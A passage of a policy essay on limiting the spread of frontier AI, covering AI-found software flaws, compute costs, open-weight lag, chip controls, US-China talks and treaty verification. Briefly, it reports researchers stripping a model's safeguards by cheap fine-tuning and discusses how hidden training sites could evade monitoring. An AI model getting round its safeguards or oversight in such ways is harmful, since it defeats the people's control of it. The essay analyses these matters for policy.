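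His evidence for this is suggestive at best. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. So some people get around bans on convenient tools, but how office workers respond to a company policy is a poor guide to how terrorists would seek a weapon.

Gomes also points out that safeguards can be removed from closed models as well as open ones. In an experiment he cites, researchers removed an OpenAI model's safeguards through the company's own customisation service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. But a company can monitor such a service or shut it down, which nobody can do with published weights.

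Gomes would build controls into chips instead of restricting models. The chips would log large training runs, check in periodically with an oversight authority, and prevent unauthorised copying of the most capable models. An international body with functions like the IAEA's would supervise the system. The restriction on copying seems incompatible with freely publishing a frontier model's weights, so the proposal would still limit the spread of the strongest models, but through hardware.

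### Software security as a test

The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can’t Export Control the Future*, expects defence against AI misuse to look more like cybersecurity than nonproliferation. The largest attempts at preparation have also been in software. Anthropic tried to create a buffer for defenders by releasing Mythos selectively.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers seem to exploit few of the flaws that AI finds. In July, Poireault (2026) put the share at about 1 percent in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. He cited a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, who said that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

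The number of exploited flaws has still risen, though more slowly than the number discovered. Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's security researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Hinton (2026) reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37 percent.

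Google's researchers attribute the increase mainly to faster attacks on flaws that are already public. An attacker can have an AI compare a program before and after an update to work out what was fixed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. Publishing a fix can therefore increase the risk to a hospital that updates its computers twice a year.

Fixes for software flaws have also fallen far behind their discovery. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November and had listed 7,349 of them in its public ledger. Of the 5,276 that were not duplicates or withdrawn, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the people who maintain the open-source software. The review behind these figures, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers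 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 15 new fixes since early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings over the same period.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counts only 4 percent of the reported flaws as patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared that figure with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws as patched. That would be about 12 percent of those reported, and it is higher because the dashboard includes fixes by maintainers who never answered the report. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products.

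AI can find possible software flaws faster than people can check them. In October Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, went through 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones.

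AI is not yet much help with the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password had two frontier models write patches for six serious flaws. The models seldom removed a flaw completely without breaking something else, and often closed one route to it but left others open. The researchers conclude that skilled engineers still need to supervise the work.

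Maintainers will also have less time to fix flaws. Anthropic is cutting the time it gives them before it publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026). It is making the change, which takes effect in 2027, because other people's AI is now more likely to find the same flaw, as *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains.

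The case for preparation is weaker than the 1 percent figure suggests. Attackers have not overwhelmed the world's software, but Anthropic was restricting Mythos the whole time, and that limit on its spread may be part of the reason. But a longer delay would do little good if maintainers kept fixing flaws at the autumn's pace. Paying more people to check and repair software would probably help more than another few months of delay. Hinton reports that Cisco's security researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which would ease the burden.

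### Why biology may differ

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines in a day, but a vaccine has to go through trials and manufacture, and then people have to take it. Defenders can also search their own code for flaws and remove them in advance, which nobody can do for the human immune system. An exploitation rate of about 1 percent is tolerable in software only because most attacks do limited damage, whereas one engineered pandemic could kill millions.

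Attackers face more obstacles in biology, however. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a would-be bioterrorist needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. They propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who use no AI. These measures are a kind of nonproliferation applied to materials instead of models, and they rely on a physical bottleneck that AI lacks. They could work well if nearly every supplier took part. Until then, the case for delaying the spread of dangerous models is stronger in biology than in software, because the preparations take longer and a single failure could do much more harm.

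### AI as an industrial contest

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject caps for a different reason, and they are not arguing for resilience. In a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and nothing that an inspector could count has changed. They see AI as a contest between industries over chips, factories, engineers and electricity. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this argument.)

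They also expect China to cheat on any treaty, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War, while American courts would make American companies comply. China is behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea everything needed to build it, including cloud access, software and skilled people.

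Keeping chips and cloud services from China would be a strict limit on spread with no cap. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that computing power and model weights are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", since American officials would have to track much of what a treaty inspector would count. The argument about cheating is stronger, because export controls do not need China's consent. But they work only while the United States and its allies control the best chips and chipmaking machines, and Dodge and Hochberg give that advantage a half-life of five to ten years.

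## How long the spread of AI can be delayed

People who want to limit the spread of AI and people who would rather prepare for it disagree partly about how long governments can keep a dangerous ability from spreading once someone has built it. For nuclear weapons, the delay has lasted decades. Five countries had tested a bomb when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, and nine have one today. For AI, this year's measurements suggest that other companies catch up within months, and that an ability can run on a home computer after perhaps a year.

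### Nuclear material and chips

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA plans its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one weapon. Making that much takes a large plant or a reactor. Inspectors can weigh the material and detect traces of it, and nobody can copy it. Centrifuges have made enrichment cheaper by using a small fraction of the electricity that older plants needed, but that change took decades.

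AI has a comparable bottleneck only during training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that one government could ever prove to another that it had deleted every copy of a model.

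*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that the atomic bomb project would have failed if a few physical constants had differed by a factor of two. Those constants are fixed, but AI developers may now gain a factor of two in a few months by improving their methods.

### Falling costs

The cost of using AI is easier to measure than the cost of training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over three years. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 to run today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

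In their example from a science test, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on PhD-level questions for about 30 cents each. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent per question, 725 times cheaper. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than fiftyfold.

Much of the difference comes from the starting point. The cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. The example is still extreme. If the fall slows steadily from the first rate to the second, a newly reached score becomes roughly 140 times cheaper in eighteen months. The timing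 is bad for anyone worried about misuse, because costs fall fastest when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Quality-adjusted list prices per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall after January 2026. But Zhu measured prices across the whole market. Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant here because they tracked the cheapest model that could do the job, which is what a criminal on a small budget wants.

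These are all costs of running an existing model. Anyone who can't get a suitable model has to train one, and the estimates for training are less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about 10, but its results range from 2 to 400, and it describes its method as quite unreliable.

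The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a lower range, 2× to 6× per year, taken from a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives higher figures, a weighted average of 60× and a median of 16×, based on how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. The estimates differ so much partly because companies often keep their training compute secret, leaving researchers only a handful of models to compare.

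These rates determine how quickly a limit on compute goes out of date. The last column below shows how long it would be before a result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only 10²⁴, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 2 years |
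| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar also buys 49 percent more chip performance each year. Combined with Ho's tenfold figure, this implies that the hardware cost of a training run falls about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $6.7 million in a year and $450,000 in two.

Small groups may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many of the measured gains come from changes that help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison that Ho describes, replacing an older design with the transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold in a tiny run and 26-fold in a run thirty times larger. A terrorist group with a few dozen chips would gain less from such a change than OpenAI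 would.

### The lag behind the frontier

Most people who want a dangerous ability will wait for an open-weight model that has it rather than train their own. Researchers usually measure that wait by taking an open-weight model's score and checking when a closed model first reached it. As of 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

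The lag between closed and open-weight models seems to be longer in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an Epoch AI index that combines cybersecurity benchmarks. The highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applies to Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills should appear about now.

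These counts can understate the delay in two ways. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders approach full marks on an old test, followers can close the gap on that test while remaining well behind at harder work. A count that starts with a model's public release also leaves out the months when only its developer could use it, so the real delay between the first model with an ability and the first open one is longer.

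The gap in capability can also grow while the lag stays the same length. Epoch AI's general capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a six-month lag is now a gap of about 7 points. If AI research speeds up, the same lag will mean a larger gap.

Open-weight models become harder to control once they can run outside a data centre. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Controls on shipments of advanced chips cannot stop people from running these models on gaming computers.

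### Distillation

Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier with far fewer chips, partly through distillation, which lets them train their own models on a stronger model's answers. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's ability while using 3 percent of its training compute. But DistilBERT's makers had full access to the original model, so a company that sees only a rival's answers presumably saves less compute.

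*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It reports that Chinese organisations use increasingly sophisticated methods to train their own models on the output of American ones, which could undercut the chip controls. This practice, called distillation, is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too.

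American developers can make distillation harder by hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to copiers, and by closing accounts that send suspiciously systematic questions. They cannot prevent it entirely while they sell access, because customers can train a model on any answer they receive.

Some evidence suggests that these safeguards now slow competitors down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That week Z.AI did release GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. The company may therefore have partly worked around the obstacle.

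### What chip controls have achieved

The controls have helped to keep China very short of computing power. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, depends on high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this lead will shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

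Multiplying the two gaps puts Huawei's output at about half a percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1 percent in 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provide in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

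Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Chinese developers also prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei does run large data centres on its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent as much as the world's largest AI data centre. It should reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but a Meta site in the United States should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then.

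Smuggling makes up some of the shortfall. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. At about $31,000 each, that would buy some 96,000 H100s, with more computing power than Huawei has at the Inner Mongolia site. Legal sales could matter more. CFR calculates that if the United States allowed the export of three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

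Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. The American rule that took effect on 19 November targets this practice. Unnamed people told The Business Times that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.AI's delayed flagship could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Some Asian data centres are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

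If the rule doubled the time between Kimi releases from six months to a year, it would add only about three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. This assumes that each new model arrives three months behind, as the latest one did. Moonshot's best model would then be three to nine months behind with a release every six months, or six on average, and three to fifteen months behind with a release every year, or nine on average. The rule would add more to Moonshot's lag if the shortage also made each new model weaker, and less to China's overall lag if another Chinese company released a strong model in between.

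So far the controls have limited China's computing power much more than the ability of its best models. They may still have held those models back considerably, since no one can observe how close to American models they would be without the controls. Having fewer chips also means running fewer copies of a model at once, which matters to an army or an economy even when the model is nearly as good as an American one. But limiting the number of copies does little to stop a terrorist, who may need only one.

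### Why a cap also slows spread

Distillation, theft and open release can spread a capability only after someone has built it. If a cap keeps the leading developers from building a dangerous capability, others have nothing to copy and must develop it themselves, with fewer chips. A limit on spread lets the leading developers keep advancing and only delays others in catching up.

Suppose the leading models gain an ability in January and open-weight models have it by July. Stricter chip controls and better safeguards against distillation might delay the open-weight models until October. A cap that held the leading models back for a year would delay them until the following January and, if the lag stayed at six months, the open-weight models until the following July.

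Barnett argues that because a model can run on few chips, containing a dangerous one after training would mean monitoring even small clusters. He thinks it would be "far less costly to avoid training dangerous models at all". A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the fall in training costs, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many efficiency gains appear only in larger runs. Kembery describes a related "slipstream effect", in which frontier models automate AI research and so make dangerous abilities cheaper to reach for developers behind the frontier.

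A cap does not stop developers behind the frontier from catching up. As training gets cheaper, someone outside the agreement could eventually exceed the cap unless governments also restrict chips and research, as MIRI's draft would. A cap also doesn't give defenders a head start with the new ability, like the one Anthropic's partners had with Mythos.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Falling training costs help the leaders too. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. If training methods also become ten times as efficient in a year, the leaders can train as if they had 50 times as much compute, while a follower with a fixed number of chips gains only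 the tenfold improvement.

This is a good answer for those who want democracies to stay ahead of China, because they care about relative position. It is much less reassuring about terrorism. As Toner points out, a terrorist needs only a fixed level of help. A better model in California does not make that help less useful. A lead gives more protection in software, if defenders fix the flaws they find before the followers catch up.

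## Whether a country that is behind would accept a cap

A cap on American companies would give only brief protection if Chinese companies exceeded it, so most plans to slow frontier AI eventually need China's agreement. Amodei wrote in his September essay that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". But in the same essay he urged the United States to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei believes these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

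A government can pressure a rival and negotiate with it at the same time, as both superpowers did in the Cold War. But if the pressure continues whether or not the rival accepts a cap, the rival has less reason to accept one.

### China's reply

China's official response to the essay was mild. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay on 14 September, two days after it appeared. He called for all parties to work together on AI and warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", but did not say whether China would consider slowing down.

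On 9 September, before Amodei published, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan presents this as a harsher reply to Amodei, but according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry was answering American complaints about distillation. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on those complaints, and offered talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation". The ministry was therefore objecting to a limit on spread, and its statement did not mention a cap.

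The sharpest criticism of the essay itself came from Chinese researchers. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's argument contradictory because it seeks China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to a commercial motive, since Chinese open-weight models compete with Anthropic's. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A state newspaper chose these people, so their views are better evidence of what Beijing is happy to publish than of what its leaders think in private.

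In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling someone at a meeting in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster expressed the same fear publicly, warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country.

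China also has its own reasons to worry about AI. Castillo and Chan mention that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had an opportunity to discuss this shared concern when they met in Washington on 24 September, but they reached no agreement on AI safety. Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember the summit as a fatal blunder.

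### Permanent second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They think Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries, an exchange they describe in their subtitle as "Trade Throttling for Pacing".

An example with invented numbers shows why a country might refuse a deal that makes it safer. Suppose Beijing values leading in AI at 100, coming second at 40, and a catastrophe at −200. If the two countries race, there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe. If they avoid one, China has a 30 percent chance of ending up in the lead. To Beijing, racing is worth

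0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40) = 32.2

Now suppose a deal would halve the chance of catastrophe but keep China second for good. It is worth

0.05 × (−200) + 0.95 × 40 = 28

China refuses the deal. It would accept if the deal left it even a 20 percent chance of taking the lead, because the deal would then be worth 39.4. It would also accept the original deal if chip controls cut its chance of winning the race from 30 percent to 10 percent, because racing would then be worth only 21.4.

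Restricting China's AI industry makes racing less promising for China, but it works as a threat only if Washington would stop once China agreed to a cap. Washington has traded export controls before. In the trade truce of October 2025, China paused its broadest controls on rare earths, and the United States shelved a rule that would have extended its own controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. The truce also showed that China can use export controls to put some pressure on the United States.

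The United States may soon have less to offer China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them robustly. If Congress passes the chip bills attached to the defence bill, a president could not promise on his own to lift their restrictions.

Thorbecke opposes this kind of trade. She wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither country treats catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. That would protect the talks from tariff disputes, but neither government could then offer its main incentives. Her approach suits modest goals, such as learning what the other side fears, better than it suits a cap.

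### Widening the lead first

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), published in Pakistan's Express Tribune, reports that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate with Beijing. It names no officials, and its historical argument closely follows that of Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who has set out the case for waiting most fully. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden and previously worked on arms control with Russia.

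In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the two presidents met in May, McGuire put China eight months behind the United States. He thinks much stricter export controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months, because China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He believes China will not accept meaningful constraints while it thinks it can catch up. Once it saw a wide and growing gap, he expects, it would welcome even modest limits on American AI and would keep to the agreement for fear of getting caught breaking it.

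McGuire's evidence includes the only official AI safety talks the American and Chinese governments held under Biden, in 2024. Washington sent technical experts, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also thinks China has not had an experience like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first nuclear agreements within nine months. He rejects both waiting for an AI disaster to have the same effect and letting China catch up in the hope that it would then cooperate.

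In the example above, McGuire would lower the value of racing, as would Goldstein and Salib, but they disagree about what China would sign afterwards. McGuire expects China to accept a poor deal once it has given up on winning, whereas Goldstein and Salib think no deal will work if it makes second place permanent. McGuire would also keep export controls out of the talks, so China could not get relief from them by agreeing to a cap.

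McGuire's plan would take time. Even if Chinese AI stopped improving tomorrow, an American lead of 8 months would take 10 months to grow to 18, and 16 months to grow to 24. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, those waits would double to 20 and 32 months. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months cannot wait for McGuire's conditions to be met, although McGuire can reply that no agreement is available sooner.

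China may also keep hoping to catch up even after the American lead has grown. Qi quotes the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Even Anthropic, which argues that democracies must lead, describes Chinese companies as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. And a wide lead could make the United States less interested in a deal. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader that is far enough ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, and McGuire does not explain why the United States would limit its own AI if it were two years ahead.

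A third group would aim for less than a cap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that McGuire treats a dialogue about risk as if it were an arms control negotiation. *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) argues that neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) looks for a path between a full treaty and waiting for China to become desperate. The one small precedent is a 2024 agreement between the two governments that a human, not an AI, would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire doubts that this will lead to further agreements, because he thinks neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

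### What rivals have accepted before

In *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on the day of the September summit, McGuire bases his case on the history of arms control. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had concluded it could not win. The main agreements mostly support him. The table also includes an older treaty among five naval powers.

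| Agreement | Limits | Equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleship tonnage of 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy | No |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers frozen at existing levels | Roughly: more Soviet launchers, more American warheads per missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Two missile defence sites each, later one | Yes |
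| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | The same ceiling on missile launchers and bombers | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched intermediate-range missiles | Yes, but with unequal cuts |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each | Yes |
| New START, 2010 (expired in 2026) | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Yes |

McGuire's main exception is the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. It also did not cover sea- and air-launched missiles, in which the Americans were ahead. McGuire explains that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had decided that his country could no longer afford the arms race. Yet even this treaty set the same limit of zero for both sides, so Gorbachev could still present it as an agreement between equals although he was giving up more.

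Governments can also accept the same limit for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration had several purposes in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. An AI cap might appeal to Washington as protection against loss of control and to Beijing as a way to slow American companies.

The Washington Naval Treaty shows that rivals can agree on openly unequal limits. Japan wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 percent. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines and Hong Kong, which left Japan the strongest navy in its own region. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the American side knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

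Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, believed that Japan could not outbuild the United States, whose economy was much larger. An unequal ratio was better for Japan than the worse one that an open race would probably have produced. This partly fits McGuire's rule, because Japan had judged that it would lose a race. But the stronger powers also gave up a good deal. The United States scrapped battleships it had already started to build, and Britain, long the leading naval power, accepted equality with the Americans.

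The inequality eventually ended the treaty. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice that it would leave. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. This supports Goldstein and Salib's point about permanent second place. Still, the treaty lasted about fourteen years, far longer than the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes to gain. If a slowdown needs to last only a few years, it might be enough for China to tolerate second place for that long.

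The effect of a ratio for AI would depend heavily on what it measured. If China could have 60 percent as much computing power as the United States, it would gain enormously, given McGuire's figure of 2 percent. If the same ratio applied to the abilities of the best models, China would have to give up some of the capability it already has. China could therefore see the same ratio as generous or insulting, so the choice of measure would be a large part of the negotiation.

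China was far behind in nuclear weapons too. Haynes (2018) explains that it declined to join limits, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller than the American and Russian ones and that the superpowers should lead the way. But in 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although it had conducted only about 45 and the United States more than a thousand. China had hurried through a last series of tests before signing, so it already had much of the data it wanted. Neither country has ratified the treaty.

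This record suggests that China would find an equal ceiling easier to accept than a proportional slowdown, especially if the ceiling were above its current level. Chinese companies could then catch up while American ones waited, which many Americans would refuse to accept. McGuire finds no case in which a leader gave up its overall strategic advantage through a bilateral treaty, and Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead. Based on this history, China has a good argument for equal terms, and Washington has little reason to think it can get a lasting deal on any others.

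### Checking that both sides comply

McGuire believes that any agreement limiting Chinese AI today would be impossible to verify. Nuclear agreements were easier to verify. Until 1987, each superpower checked the other's missiles almost entirely through its own intelligence, such as satellite photographs of silos. The INF Treaty then added intrusive inspections. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot photograph a training run. An AI agreement would probably need chip counts, monitoring inside data centres, and evaluators inside companies.

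A chip count would start from manufacturers' sales records, and inspectors would check that the chips were at the locations their owners had declared. The count would miss smuggled chips and any that a country made in secret. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so this equals about a million H100s.

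Even a small error in the chip count could matter. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, about 26,000 H100s, less than 3 percent of a million chips, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. With MIRI's much lower ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 260 chips could break the cap in the same time. A stricter cap is therefore harder to check, which is why MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips is so low.

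Data-centre monitoring could show what declared chips are doing. Inspectors could compare a company's training records with the centre's electricity use and the traffic between its chips. That traffic is usually much heavier during training than when many copies of a finished model answer separate questions. This distinction is becoming less useful because much of the work in reinforcement learning looks a lot like ordinary use. Monitoring also would not reveal that a company had found a better training method and could now build a dangerous model within the agreement's compute limit.

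Evaluators inside a company could notice that, because they could test unreleased models, talk to researchers, and learn about incidents that no outsider would see. They would miss work that managers hid or that a government had moved to a military laboratory. Each country would also suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Evaluators from a neutral country might be more acceptable, but they would still learn commercial and military secrets, and the leading country would have more secrets to lose.

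Evaluators would also find it difficult to pass on what they learned, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment show. American readers can at least decide how far they trust METR. If the Chinese government received only a conclusion about an American company, it would have to trust both the evaluators and the company that had cut material from their report.

Each verification method covers some of the others' gaps. An accurate chip count helps inspectors estimate the maximum size of a secret project, and evaluators can warn them when better AI techniques make the agreed compute limit too high. *AI and Arms Control* argues that policymakers can improve the chances of an agreement in advance by shaping how the technology develops. For example, governments could require tamper-resistant usage records in new chips before they agree on any cap. Adding them to millions of chips already in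 use would be much harder.

The hardest violation to detect would still be a secret site that used smuggled chips and methods copied from declared companies. With 26,000 H100s, it would draw about 36 megawatts. A satellite could probably see the building, but many ordinary data centres use as much power, and inspectors would have only three months to identify the one breaking the agreement.

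## Whether the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain

Article VI of the NPT sets no numerical limit, so governments that disagree about whether the nuclear powers have kept it usually also disagree about what it requires. Inspectors can check an agreement that limits missiles or chips because it sets a number.

### A duty to disarm or a duty to try

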